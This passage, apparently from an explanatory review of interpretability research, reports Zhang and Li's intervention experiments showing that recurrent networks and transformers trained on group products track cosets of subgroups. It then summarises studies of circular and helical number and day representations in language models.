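| LSTM 1 | 7 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| LSTM 2 | 3 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| LSTM 3 | 7 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| GRU 1 | 3 | 97.1% | 94.2% | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| GRU 2 | 3 | 98.5% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 98.4% |
| GRU 3 | 3 | 98.7% | 98.1% | 97.4% | 98.8% |

Across all 18 saved versions, swapping only the coset directions moved the answers to the donor's coset 90.0% to 99.9% of the time, while swapping everything else left them in the recipient's coset 89.1% to 99.9% of the time. In one LSTM and one GRU, Zhang and Li also inserted random states of the same length or shuffled the coordinates of the donor's state. The answers then matched the donor's coset 4% to 6.5% of the time, close to the 5% expected by chance.

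The two LSTMs with seven coset directions show how the swap can detect what a plot misses. These directions split into a three-dimensional part and a four-dimensional part. By the orbit rule, the averages in the three-dimensional part should form a dodecahedron with a separate corner for every coset, so a plot of that part would look as convincing as in the other four networks. But swapping that part alone moved the answers to the donor's coset only 16% to 17% of the time. Swapping the four-dimensional part alone succeeded about 21% of the time, and swapping both succeeded over 99% of the time.

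Linear classifiers can mislead in the same way. Zhang and Li trained some on the raw states and others on states rescaled so that every coordinate varied equally. Both kinds identified the coset accurately. Swapping the directions used by the classifiers trained on raw states transferred the coset, but those trained on rescaled states could use directions that had little effect on the answers.

Zhang and Li planned parts of this analysis after seeing the stages, and they added the GRUs' learning rate after a higher rate had produced no coset stage. They also registered a stricter test in advance, which used five new LSTMs trained on S₅ and required success in at least three. Only one network qualified, because the plan called for a stage with a particular kind of subgroup of order 2. In that network, 59 directions separated the 60 cosets. Keeping only these directions left 99.9% of answers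 in the correct coset, while removing them left 4.0%. Keeping only a random set of 59 directions left 7.3% in the correct coset, while removing that set left 99.9%.

That network did use a coset state, but the transformations fitted to its inputs did not combine the way they must in a representation. A second registered test covered two networks with subgroups of order 3, and only one met the thresholds. The evidence for coset states is therefore strong in the networks that Zhang and Li examined closely, but other networks may not share the tidy geometry of the A₅ networks.

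### What transformers track on the same task

Standard transformers trained on running products also learned cosets, but only those of normal subgroups. On A₄, one transformer predicted the correct coset of the normal subgroup of order 4 in 99.96% of cases after the first 16 positions. It predicted the exact product in 24.98% of cases, about what guessing among the coset's four members would give.

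Zhang and Li explain these plateaus with the commutator subgroup, the smallest normal subgroup whose cosets multiply commutatively. They prove that, for products of three or more elements, the coset containing the product is all that one can always work out without knowing the order of the inputs. If this subgroup has f elements and the inputs are random, the best possible accuracy without knowing the order approaches 1/f as the sequence grows. Shuffling the earlier inputs barely changed the transformers' outputs beyond the first few positions, which fits this explanation. On A₅, the commutator subgroup is the whole group, and the transformers' accuracy was about 1/60, no better than chance.

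To avoid assuming the answer, Zhang and Li also grouped products by how similar the transformers' predictions for them were. In 38 of 41 saved networks across nine groups, this gave exactly the cosets of the commutator subgroup. The other three separated every element. Five transformers trained on S₅ showed no sign of a non-normal subgroup at any of 7,430 checks during training, while LSTMs and GRUs trained on the same group passed through several. With a different training recipe, 5 of 21 transformers learned finer cosets that depend on the order of the inputs, but these also came from normal subgroups.

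The rules for multiplying cosets suggest a reason. A network that reads one element at a time can track the right cosets of any subgroup, but one that combines summaries of separate stretches of the sequence needs a normal subgroup. However, the difference does not hold for every transformer. When Zhang and Li fed each position's final output back into the first layer at the next position, one transformer trained on S₄ went through a stage with a non-normal subgroup of order 8. This happened again when they repeated the run with the same random seed, but not with two other seeds.

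### Circles and helices in language models

Researchers have run similar tests on language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week in a circle. When they changed a day's position on the circle while the model was answering questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, the answers shifted towards those for the new day. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted a helix to three models' activations for numbers. The helix combines a straight line, which records size, with circles of several periods, including 10 and 100. Inserting points from the fitted helix into the models restored much of their tendency to give the correct sum, so the models use this structure when they add. They argue that the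 models add by the clock algorithm, but they did not work out how the neurons turn the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b.
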